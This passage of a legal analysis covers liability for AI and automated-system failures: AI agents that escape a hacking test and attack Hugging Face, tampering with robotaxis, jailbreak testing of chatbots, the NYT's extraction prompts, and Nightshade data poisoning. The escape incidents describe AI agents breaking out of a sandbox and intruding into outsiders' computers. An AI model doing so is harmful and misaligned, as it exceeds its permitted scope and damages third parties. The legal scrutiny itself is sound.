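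That argument has limited value for the July incident. Even if OpenAI could not have guaranteed containment, it could have monitored the agents more closely and stopped them sooner, which would have reduced Hugging Face's losses. A company also needs a stronger reason to run a dangerous test at all when it has less confidence in its containment.

Showing that its competitors were equally careless would not help OpenAI much. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

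#### Causation and foreseeability

Hugging Face must show that proper care would probably have prevented at least some of the harm, and that the harm was of a foreseeable kind. A defendant sometimes escapes liability because another person's unexpected act came between its carelessness and the injury. OpenAI would struggle to make this argument about its own agents, and Section 1714.46 makes it harder still. OpenAI had told the agents to practise hacking, and the obvious danger of letting them out was that they would hack somebody.

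Foreseeability also depends on which incidents are public. Before July 21, a small AI company could plausibly have said that it had never heard of a model breaking out of a test and attacking an outsider. After that day every developer had been warned, and by the end of September the known examples involved all four of the largest American AI companies. Google's May incident could have warned Google, but other developers could not have known about it. Anthropic's tests likewise took place before it had heard about OpenAI's. Anthropic could still be liable for leaving the connection open, because a company does not need precedents to know that it should check whether a hacking test is connected to the internet.

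If Hugging Face was careless too, California courts would reduce its compensation in proportion. With $1 million in losses and 20% of the blame, it would recover $800,000.

#### Liability without fault

For a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, American courts make the person responsible pay for the harm even if they were careful. Plaintiffs may argue that the same rule should cover tests in which advanced AI agents try to hack systems. Courts consider, among other things, whether reasonable care can remove the danger. If EFF is right that ordinary precautions would have been enough, courts have little reason to go beyond negligence. The case for liability without fault gets stronger with evidence that no one can reliably contain these agents, so a company that defends itself by saying escapes are unavoidable may help the plaintiffs.

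### The outside system case

When a company's AI agent goes beyond a test and enters outsiders' computers, the company is the most likely defendant. A victim could also sue the engineers who ran the test, but the company has more money and is liable for its employees' torts. If a contractor ran the test, the contract may determine which of them ultimately pays, but it cannot take away the outsider's right to sue either one.

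The result depends mostly on what the company knew and when.

| Situation | Crime under the CFAA? | Negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| The company checked the environment carefully and had no sign of trouble | Very unlikely | Probably not |
| It left a connection open by mistake | Very unlikely | Probably |
| Agents had escaped before, and it restarted the test without dealing with the cause | Possible, but intentional access is hard to prove | Very probably |
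| Staff saw the agent in a stranger's computer and let it continue | Probably, from that moment | Yes, perhaps with punitive damages |

Anthropic's account of its first three incidents fits the second row, and LASST's account of OpenAI is close to the third. OpenAI might answer that it addressed the cause on July 5 but its repair failed, which would put its case closer to the second row.

A company that told its agent to attack a particular machine, honestly believing the machine was its own, would have a good defence to a criminal charge. But it might well be liable in negligence if it could have checked the address in a minute.

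As soon as the company discovers the intrusion, it should stop the agent, keep the records and tell the owner. This limits the damage and makes an accusation of wilful blindness much less plausible.

### State investigations

State attorneys general who rely on consumer protection law do not have to prove that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's computers. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had violated the state's consumer protection laws. He accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Earlier that month, he and 14 other attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records and halt its internal hacking tests.

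Consumer protection law is an odd fit because Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer of OpenAI. These laws mostly deal with companies that mislead or mistreat the public. A claim would be stronger if OpenAI told customers its products were safe while knowing that its agents were escaping.

Eight other states took roughly that approach when they sued OpenAI separately on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Most of the examples concern harm to users, especially children, with the Hugging Face incident as additional evidence. Iowa also brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so its case may be the first to show whether a state can treat an unsafe test as a violation in itself.

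The Alabama investigation may matter most for the evidence it uncovers. A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal messages, and OpenAI's would show whether anyone there foresaw the attack, which both prosecutors and private plaintiffs would want to know.

### Should developers have a shield?

On September 30, 2026, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse of those systems. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to combat attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

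A new statute could close the gap in the CFAA, for example by making it an offence to run an agent in reckless disregard of the risk that it will enter other people's computers. Testers' liability would depend on the wording. An accident during a test might not count as "misuse", and a law that covers users as well as makers could apply to a lone researcher who runs an agent on a downloaded model.

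Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that AI companies wanted liability shields, or exemptions from competition law so that they could coordinate on safety. He opposed shielding them because he thought the best way to guarantee safety was to make companies liable "for what they build and generate". Uren agrees and considers the hacking incidents foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented.

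Companies have a serious argument for some protection from liability. These tests are meant to find out what a model can do before criminals have something similar, and a developer that fears lawsuits may run fewer of them. It may also search less hard for accidents. Anthropic found its incidents by going through old records, and two of the victims might otherwise never have known.

A full shield from liability would leave victims to pay for damage from tests they never agreed to. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (July 29, 2026) urged Congress not to let the public, other organisations and critical infrastructure bear most of the burden. Negligence law already protects a company that took reasonable care. Courts also generally refuse to treat safety improvements made after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness, so a company can repair its test environment without weakening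 its defence. Congress could encourage disclosure more directly by reducing penalties for companies that promptly report an intrusion, while still requiring them to pay for the damage.

Liability is limited by what a company can pay. In a stock market filing of November 2026, quoted in the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover. The threat of a lawsuit can give a developer good reason to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but it is much less useful against a disaster that would bankrupt the developer anyway. For those risks, Congress would need rules that apply before the test begins.

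## May one provoke failures in self-driving cars and other machines in public?

A person who puts stickers on a stop sign to fool a car acts deliberately, whereas nobody at OpenAI decided to enter Hugging Face's computers. The offences that apply on the road are much older than self-driving cars and mostly concern the sign, the vehicle or the danger to people. A prosecutor doesn't have to show how the car's software works or settle whether a misleading sign is a kind of hacking, a question that Calo, Evtimov and colleagues left open.

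### Altering a sign

In California, altering the traffic sign in the road case is an offence in itself. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21464* bars anyone without lawful authority from defacing an official traffic sign or attaching "any material or substance" to it. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $5,000. If someone is injured or killed, the fine is $5,000 to $10,000, and the offender can also go to prison.

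A researcher who puts a few stickers on a sign to test whether cars still recognise it therefore commits the same offence as a vandal, even if human drivers can still read the sign. Other states have similar laws. In New York, defacing a sign includes changing its appearance with paint, ink or chalk, according to the New York State Senate. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 47.36.130 Meddling with signs prohibited* (2024) also covers attempts.

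Putting up a new sign can be illegal too. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21465* forbids displaying a sign in view of a highway if it imitates or hides an official one or "attempts to direct the movement of traffic".

An object that only machines mistake for a traffic sign is harder to classify. Suppose a man hangs a poster on his own fence that people see as abstract art but self-driving cars detect as a stop sign. No human would think it resembled an official sign, but if he designed it to make cars stop, he was attempting to direct traffic, and his notes could prove it. The case against him is much weaker if he just liked the pattern. No reported decision seems to have addressed a sign that only machines can read.

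### Interfering with a vehicle

Blocking a sensor on a stranger's car may be a different offence, tampering with a vehicle. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1821. Tampering With a Vehicle (Veh. Code, § 10852)* (2025), a standard jury instruction, requires the prosecution to prove that the defendant wilfully damaged or tampered with someone else's vehicle without the owner's consent. The defendant need not have meant to hurt anyone or break the law. The law firm Shouse Law explains that tampering with a vehicle means interfering with it, so putting tape over a camera would probably be enough.

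Criminal mischief, which California calls vandalism, usually requires damage. The Model Penal Code's definition also covers tampering with someone's property in a way that endangers people, even if nothing breaks.

Many states also punish reckless endangerment, which means recklessly putting someone else at risk of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. California has no general offence of that name, though a death could lead to a manslaughter charge. The tester in the road case would struggle to deny that she knew of the risk, because someone who hides a stop sign from a car at a busy junction knows that the car may drive straight through. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot, by contrast, often cannot predict what it will output.

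If there is a crash, the victims can also sue for negligence. California courts presume that a person was negligent if she broke a safety law and caused the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. The tester could reply that a well-designed car should cope with a defaced sign. Suppose a passenger has $100,000 in medical bills and a jury awards another $200,000 for pain and suffering. If the jury blames the tester for 60% of the accident and the manufacturer for 40%, the passenger could collect all the medical bills from the tester but only 60% of the rest, or $220,000 in total. The tester could then try to recover part of the medical bills from the manufacturer.

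### The San Francisco cone protests

In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a group that opposes cars of all kinds, began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The activists wanted to draw attention to a state commission's upcoming decision on whether to let the two services expand. AFP's *San Francisco's race for robo-taxis cleaves sharp divide over safety* (2023) reported that they did this dozens of times in a week.

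Waymo called the cone protests vandalism and said it would notify the police, according to Mission Local (2023). Cruise complained that the protests risked causing traffic congestion, but told VICE that they had not significantly affected its service (*‘Week of Cone’*). VICE also asked Waymo how using a cone could be vandalism when California law requires someone to deface, damage or destroy property. Waymo had not answered by the time VICE published the article.

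The police had not yet said whether the protests were a crime when Mission Local asked them. The activists were also unsure, so they insisted on anonymity in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023). There is no report that anyone was charged over the cones.

Waymo probably chose the wrong offence in vandalism. Tampering fits much better, because a cone placed on a car interferes with it, as intended, but need not scratch it. Another California law forbids interfering with a vehicle's mechanism so as to affect "the driver's control", but a protester could argue that a driverless car has no driver.

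Endangerment would have been harder to prove. The activists had rules against stopping cars at bus stops, in the middle of junctions or with passengers inside. These precautions are evidence against recklessness, but they did not always work. One night the activists tried to stop a Waymo with dark windows and heard a woman inside shouting at them. They also knew that a stalled car could get in the way of an ambulance, since this was one of the main complaints about robotaxis. The city's police and fire departments had counted 55 cases in six months of self-driving cars obstructing rescue work.

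Taking the cones could also have caused trouble. AFP described them as stolen from the streets, while the activists told Mission Local that they collected abandoned cones and left those marking real hazards. Removing a cone that marks an open manhole would be far more dangerous than putting one on a car.

### Later prosecutions and new laws

Prosecutors have had less difficulty when people damaged the cars. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) announced an arrest for slashing robotaxis' tyres, which led to 17 vandalism counts. KQED reported that some of the cars were carrying passengers and that Waymo said it was also trying to recover its losses. That year, police also identified a 14-year-old as the suspect in the burning of an empty robotaxi (San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Autonomous Vehicle Arson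 Update* (2024)).

In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man who had allegedly attacked a Waymo in the street, and he faced possible vandalism charges (MyNewsLA, *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026). *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), published the same month, described how vandalism of another car had left its passenger helpless and in grave danger. After such reports, someone who disables a robotaxi cannot easily claim that he never thought about the people inside.

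Police still have trouble dealing with minor interference. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that there have been about 30 attacks since September 2026, apparently by one man. Police are not sure that they can charge him with a crime.

California's newest laws deal with the companies instead. One lets police cite manufacturers when driverless cars break traffic rules (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). Another allows fines, from 2028, of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*). Neither appears to create a separate offence of interfering with a self-driving car. But if a protester's cone led to a fine, the company would have a new reason to sue the protester.

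Some of the older laws also apply to other machines. The California jury instruction defines a vehicle as a device that can move people or things on a road, which could include a delivery robot. Drones have stronger protection because federal law treats them as aircraft, and deliberately disabling an aircraft is a serious crime. Jamming the radio signals that a machine uses to navigate can violate federal communications law, even if the tester owns the machine.

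### Closed tracks and the tester's own car

A tester can avoid most of these offences by using her own car and staying off public roads. The table is based on California's sign and tampering laws and the general rules on endangerment and negligence.

| Test | Sign offence? | Vehicle tampering? | Endangerment or negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a real stop sign that strangers' cars pass | Yes | Doubtful, if she never touches a car | Likely |
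| Tape over a sensor on a stranger's robotaxi | No | Yes | Depends on whether the car might move |
| Tape over a sensor on her own car, on a public road | No | No | Likely, if other people are nearby |
| Her own car and a replica sign on a closed track | No | No | Only if she puts someone there at risk |

The sign offence does not apply to the replica because section 21464 covers only official devices. The track should also be out of sight of any highway, since section 21465 covers imitation signs visible from one. Justia's *Vehicle Code Chapter 4. Theft And Injury Of Vehicles* (2010) shows that tampering with someone else's car is an offence even on private land, so a tester who rents the car needs the rental company's permission.

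The Dawn Project, a safety campaign founded by the software executive Dan O'Dowd, filmed a Tesla running over child-sized dummies on a closed track in 2022. It then began a national television campaign against Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver assistance system. In a letter dated August 11, Tesla demanded that the group take down the videos, which it called defamatory and misleading, according to GDN Online. Tesla's lawyers complained that the group had shown "unsafe and improper use" of the system, according to Gizmodo Australia.

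Tesla objected mainly to the claims made in the films. According to IOL, its letter relied on a report by the news site Electrek that Full Self-Driving had "never engaged" during the test. If so, the films were seriously misleading, but the tester had still not endangered a child. The Dawn Project stood by its results and in February 2023 paid for a Super Bowl advertisement with similar footage. Tesla does not appear to have sued, so no court has decided who was right.

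A Tesla supporter who tried to prove the opposite took a much greater legal risk by testing the system with a real child in front of the car and the child's parent behind the wheel. The car stopped, and YouTube later removed the video. The test would have been unsafe and unlawful even on a closed track, because a parent cannot consent to a serious and needless risk to a child's life.

### The conviction of Rafaela Vasquez

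A company may test its own self-driving car on public roads if it follows the state's rules, but an employee who tests it carelessly can still commit a crime. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was the backup driver, employed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

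Prosecutors charged the Uber safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. They accused her of being distracted by her phone, which she had denied using when questioned by investigators (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (WSIU, 2023). The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation (TTNews, *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*).

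Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, a more blameworthy mental state than the criminal negligence in the original charge, but it does not require a death. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much a backup driver can reasonably rely on the car.

Vasquez's lawyers argued that Uber should share responsibility because it had not put a second employee in the car and had turned off the automatic emergency braking. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that her inattention was the main cause, according to IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash*. The board also listed Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

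Prosecutors in Yavapai County, who reviewed the case first, announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber, and gave little explanation. One likely obstacle is that Arizona usually holds a company guilty of a serious crime only if its directors or senior managers took part in it or recklessly tolerated it. That is harder to prove than that one driver was looking away from the road. Uber faced no criminal charge but settled with members of Herzberg's family.

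Vasquez did not stop the car when it failed, but she was not trying to make it fail. Someone who provokes the same failure among pedestrians would have a weaker defence, because they would be creating the danger deliberately.

### Clothing and make-up that defeat cameras

In most of the United States, people may wear patterns or make-up that prevent a camera from recognising them, because they have no general duty to be recognisable to a machine. However, a shop or stadium can refuse to let them in, and wearing a disguise to commit a crime can lead to further charges.

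Some states restrict masks in public. Virginia, for example, makes it a felony to cover much of one's face to hide one's identity, with exceptions for holiday costumes, work and health. A patterned jumper leaves the face uncovered, so it falls outside such a law. It is less clear whether the law covers make-up that hides most of the face but leaves the wearer recognisable to friends. In England and Wales, police can order people to remove items worn mainly to conceal their identity, but only in places where a senior officer has authorised this.

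The rules for number plates are much stricter. California forbids altering a plate to prevent the police from capturing it electronically, so a pattern that defeats only cameras is illegal even if people can still read the number.

Someone who stands at the kerb in a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it, hoping to halt robotaxis, is arguably displaying an imitation sign in view of a highway. A shirt that hides a person from a car's cameras is probably lawful, but it mostly endangers the wearer. If she steps into the road to test it and a car hits her, a court could reduce her compensation because she helped cause the accident.

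## May campaigners, journalists and artists make an AI fail to prove a point?

The activists who put cones on robotaxis wanted attention for their cause and weren't trying to help Waymo improve its cars. Other people who provoke failures in automated systems also have their own aims. A journalist may want a story, a copyright owner may want evidence for a lawsuit, and an artist may want to make her pictures troublesome to train on. The law gives none of them a special right to provoke failures, but it doesn't require them to help the company either.

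### X's lawsuit against Media Matters

The best-known lawsuit over a supposedly staged test concerns software that places advertisements. In November 2023 Media Matters for America, a left-leaning watchdog, reported that X, formerly Twitter, had shown major brands' advertisements next to antisemitic and neo-Nazi posts. Many companies then stopped advertising on X, according to Fortune (2024), and X sued Media Matters within days.

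X did not deny that the advertisements had appeared there. It alleged that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and large advertisers, and had refreshed its feed until the software placed the companies' advertisements beside the extremists' posts. X said that for three of the brands, no other account among more than 500 million had seen the pairing. It sued for interference with its relationships with advertisers and for business disparagement, which requires a false statement, malice and lost money.

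Media Matters replied that its screenshots were genuine. It also had a good reason to look for even one brand's ad beside a toxic post. X's chief executive had said that brands were protected from this, and one example can disprove that claim, however much work it took to find.

Truth is normally a complete defence, but courts consider the impression a whole article gives. In *Turner v. KTRK Television* (2000), the Texas Supreme Court held that a broadcast can be defamatory even if every statement in it is true, because leaving out or rearranging facts can create a substantially false impression. Media Matters's method proved its point if it merely told readers that X's software could produce these pairings, but the screenshots are not enough if it led readers to believe that ordinary users often saw them.

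An older dispute, over truck safety, shows the risk of hiding how a test was staged. In 1992 the NBC programme *Dateline* filmed a General Motors pickup catching fire in a crash, without telling viewers that the crew had helped to start the fire with small incendiary devices attached to the truck. General Motors sued the following February, and NBC apologised on air the next day, even though the fire was real and critics had serious evidence against the trucks' fuel tanks.

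In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, refused to dismiss X's lawsuit. He had to assume at that stage that X's allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Media Matters had misled anyone. The two sides have since argued mostly about documents and about where to hold the case. In July 2025 an appeals court told the trial court to reconsider moving it to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid* (2025). Two months later the judge again refused to move it, as Koenig reported in *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit* (2025).

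In April 2026 the Texas court ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process, according to Brewer's *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (2026). Testers should therefore expect a company that sues them to ask for their notes and internal messages. As of early December 2026, no court was reported to have ruled on whether the article was false.

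X also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. An appeals court let those cases continue, and Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation into the group. A federal judge blocked the investigation in August 2025 after finding signs of "retaliatory animus", according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025), and that dispute was still going on in May 2026.

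### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports about hate speech and misinformation on the platform. CCDH had collected posts with an automated tool, which X's terms prohibited, and had allegedly borrowed another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a company that analyses X's data. X claimed breach of contract, violation of the CFAA and two torts concerning Brandwatch's contract. It sought at least tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

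X did not sue CCDH for defamation, so it would not have had to prove that CCDH wrote anything false. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote in the *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (FindLaw).

The contract claim failed because of the damages X sought. X had not alleged that CCDH could have foreseen the loss of advertisers when it opened its account and accepted the terms in 2019. The advertisers had left because of what CCDH published, not because it had collected posts. X's lawyers conceded that they had alleged no damages that X would have suffered if CCDH had collected the data and thrown it away. Judge Breyer also rejected the CFAA claim, because X had not alleged the kind of technological harm that the Act requires.

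Undercover reporters had won a similar argument in *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999). Two ABC employees lied on job applications to get hired by the supermarket chain Food Lion and film how it handled food. Food Lion did not sue for defamation, and an appeals court refused to let it recover damages for the broadcast through other claims. The company was left with two dollars in damages, one for trespass and one for the reporters' disloyalty to it as employees.

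Under these cases, if the chatbot researcher breaks the terms of service and publishes what she finds, the company will have difficulty recovering revenue from lost customers unless it can prove that her article was false. But Judge Breyer did not decide whether X's ban on automated collection was valid, so CCDH's victory did not establish a right to ignore the terms of service for research.

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The judges appeared sceptical at the hearing, and one questioned X's claim for contract damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court had issued no reported decision by early December 2026.

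### Laws against suits meant to silence critics

Judge Breyer used California's anti-SLAPP law, which is meant to end weak lawsuits against speech before they become expensive. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". The defendant must first show that a claim arises from speech on a public issue or from related activity. The company that sued must then show a reasonable probability of winning. If it can't, the court strikes the claim and the company normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

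Collecting information for a report counts as activity related to free speech. X argued that CCDH could not break a contract and then call it free speech, but the judge said that any illegality matters only at the second step. A journalist who jailbreaks a chatbot for an article would probably pass the first step too, but she would still lose at the second step if the company had a strong claim.

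The protection depends on where the company sues and under which law. California's law covers only claims under state law, so it does not apply to CFAA claims. Media Matters could not use the Texas equivalent because the federal appeals court for Texas held in *Klocke v. Watson* (2019) that the Texas law does not apply in federal court. *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal* (Turner, Laidman et al., 2025) explains that even in California, a defendant in federal court who loses an anti-SLAPP motion can no longer appeal immediately. She may have to pay for years of litigation before she can appeal.

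### How to report a provoked failure

X's main complaint is that the Media Matters article left out how much work it took to produce the pairings. A tester can avoid this accusation by reporting how many times she tried, how often she succeeded and how her test differed from ordinary use.

Suppose a reporter wants to know whether a homework chatbot will give teenagers dangerous dieting advice. She asks it ordinary questions in 1,000 conversations and tries to provoke a bad answer in another 500.

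| | Ordinary questions | Provocative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 500 |
| Dangerous answers | 0 | 12 |
| Success rate | 0% | 2.4% |
| Likely range of the true rate | Below 0.3% | 1.4% to 4.1% |

She can accurately write that the chatbot gave dangerous advice in 12 of the 500 conversations in which she tried to provoke it, and in none of the 1,000 ordinary ones. If she prints only the worst answer under the headline "Homework chatbot tells teenagers to starve", the company can say she misled readers about how the chatbot usually behaves, even though the answer is genuine.

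A low rate can still be important. If each attempt has a 2.4% chance of success, a determined teenager who tries 20 times has about a 38% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. The reporter can include this figure as long as she says it assumes the attempts are independent.

She should also record the date, the version of the model and the settings, and keep the failed attempts, because deleting them would look bad in court. She does not have to print a prompt that could help someone cause harm, but she should say that she has withheld it and offer it to the company.

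### Contracts that forbid publishing results

Some software contracts prohibit customers from publishing test results. The database industry calls these prohibitions DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published test results annoyed Oracle in the 1980s. Agreements between AI companies and outside evaluators can contain similar restrictions.

For ordinary users, the federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 usually voids contract terms that forbid or penalise an individual's review or "performance assessment" of a product. That wording seems to cover an article about how often a chatbot fails. The Act applies to standard contracts that customers have no real chance to negotiate. In 2003, a New York court had already stopped the maker of McAfee antivirus software from telling customers that they could not publish reviews or test results without its consent.

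The 2016 Act has gaps. It protects individuals, so it may not cover a newspaper that opens a business account in its own name. It doesn't cover a contract that an evaluator has negotiated, and companies can still protect trade secrets and sue for defamation. It also invalidates only the ban on publishing. If the terms forbid jailbreaks as well, the chatbot researcher may publish her results but has still broken the contract by getting them.

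### Did The New York Times hack ChatGPT?

Someone who makes an AI fail in order to support a lawsuit has to persuade a judge, and the other side will examine the test closely. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, it attached an exhibit showing passages from its articles that a model had reproduced almost word for word.

OpenAI answered in February 2024 that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" (Carrier Management, 2024). It accused the newspaper of exploiting a bug with deceptive prompts that violated the terms of use. According to Legal Reader's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT Before Filing Copyright Lawsuit* (2024), OpenAI said the newspaper had tried tens of thousands of prompts.

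The Times replied that it had needed to give ChatGPT only the opening words or sentences of Times articles, and that OpenAI was treating the detection of a theft as the offence (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts*, 2024). It called the hacking accusation "as irrelevant as it is false" (IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*, 2025).

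Both sides have a point. The exhibit is good evidence that the model memorised the articles, since it could hardly reproduce long passages word for word otherwise, no matter who typed the prompt or why. But the exhibit shows little about how often ordinary users receive copied articles, which matters for deciding whether ChatGPT takes readers away from the newspaper.

Copyright owners have long tested suspected infringers. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), a portrait studio sent an investigator to ask a photo shop to copy the studio's pictures. The shop argued that the studio had in effect authorised the copies. An appeals court disagreed, because the investigator's job was to help stop the copying. OpenAI would face the same difficulty if it argued that the Times had consented to the output of the newspaper's own prompts.

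In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein relied on the examples when he let the newspapers' claims of contributory infringement go ahead. These claims held OpenAI and Microsoft responsible for copying by users. MLex's *News outlets' examples of alleged infringement sustain copyright claims, US judge finds* (2025) quotes his reference to "more than 100 pages of examples" from the Times. This was an early ruling on whether the allegations were sufficient, and he did not decide how typical the examples were.

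That success mattered less after the Supreme Court narrowed liability for contributory infringement in *Cox v. Sony* (2026). The newspapers then dropped their theory that the companies had contributed materially to users' copying. Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

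The main case continues, and the frequency of copying is now one of its central disputes. In OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company compares ordinary conversations with deliberate attempts to extract articles:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million real conversations | 24 word-for-word copies, or 0.00012% |
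| OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles | 2.3% of the articles' content, on average |
| Publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

These figures come from one side's brief, but they support OpenAI's argument that readers do not use ChatGPT as a free copy of the newspaper. The copying is still not trivial, since at the rate in the first row, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copied passages. The rate is low partly because OpenAI added guardrails to prevent copying, and it has no bearing on whether OpenAI was entitled to train on the articles.

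Stein has not ruled on these arguments, and both defendants have asked for a hearing. According to PPC Land, the publishers have not yet asked for judgment against OpenAI over its models' outputs, because they are waiting for a decision on a request to sanction the company.

### Must the tester hand over her failed attempts?

OpenAI has tried since 2024 to obtain the prompts behind the Times's exhibit, including those that failed to reproduce articles. In March 2026 it also asked to question the consultant who worked on the exhibit (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026).

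Courts have mostly protected tests that lawyers run before a lawsuit. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors showed that ChatGPT could summarise their books. A magistrate judge first ordered them to hand over every test result, including the unsuccessful ones that OpenAI accused them of leaving out (Duane Morris, 2024). The district judge reversed that part of the order. She ruled that the unused prompts were opinion work product because they reflected how the lawyers thought about the case, and that OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for them (eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs*, 2024). A court in the same district later ruled similarly in a case against Anthropic, according to Mondaq.

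A reporter who tests a chatbot on her own for an article cannot rely on this rule, because no lawyer designed the test for a lawsuit. Journalists have some other protection for unpublished material, but it varies by state. Relying on the rule can also hurt a plaintiff, because a judge or jury may be less impressed by ten striking outputs if the plaintiff refuses to say how many attempts they took.

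### Can a tester sue over what she went looking for?

A person can sue in federal court only if she has standing: the defendant must have caused her a real injury that the court can remedy. The Times can easily claim standing because it owns the articles. Standing is harder to establish for someone who exposed herself to a violation just to find out whether it would happen.

The Supreme Court's leading case is *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, asked Havens Realty about apartments in Virginia to see whether it discriminated, with no intention of renting one. The company told her that nothing was available, but told a white tester that there were vacancies. The Court let Coleman sue because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, and the lie had violated that right. The company had told the white tester the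 truth, so he could not sue on the same ground.

A Black tester who gets the same false information from a landlord's AI leasing assistant should be able to rely on this case. The result is less certain if one researcher invents a Black applicant and a white one and types both sets of messages herself. She may have good evidence of discrimination, but the invented applicants have no rights, and the company could argue it never treated her differently from anyone else. Recruiting real people as testers would make a stronger case.

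The Supreme Court left open how far tester standing goes in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023). Deborah Laufer, who is disabled, had sued hundreds of hotels where she did not plan to stay because their websites lacked the accessibility information that federal rules required. After a court disciplined one of her lawyers, she dropped her case, and the Supreme Court dismissed it without deciding whether she had standing. Justice Thomas would have ruled against her. In his view, she was not claiming, as Coleman had, that anyone had discriminated against her by refusing her information.

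Lower courts therefore still disagree about whether testers who look for missing information on websites can sue. An AI tester is in a much better position if a statute gives her a personal right and the system violates her right. If she only shows that a chatbot can break the law, she may have a news story or a complaint for a regulator, but she cannot sue. State courts can be more generous about who may sue, as LASST hopes in its California case against OpenAI.

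Provoking an output can also weaken a defamation claim over it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled against Walters in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the answer. Someone who gets a chatbot to insult him would have an even weaker claim, because a defamatory statement must reach someone else, and people generally cannot recover damages for publication they arranged themselves.

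### Artists who poison their own pictures

Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice but that mislead models trained on them. This is a form of data poisoning, although the artist alters only her own work. A poisoned picture of a dog may teach a model to associate the word "dog" with cats. In the team's experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to spoil a leading image generator's response to a particular word.

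The CFAA could apply because the offence in section 1030(a)(5)(A) does not require access to anyone's computer. A prosecutor might argue that the artist knowingly caused the transmission of information by posting the picture. She intended it to make a model malfunction, which impairs the integrity of a program, and the model's owner had not agreed to this.

The artist's first reply is that she sends nothing to anyone, because the AI company's software takes the picture from her own website. This isn't a complete answer, because the law can punish criminals who hide malicious code on a website and wait for visitors to fetch it.

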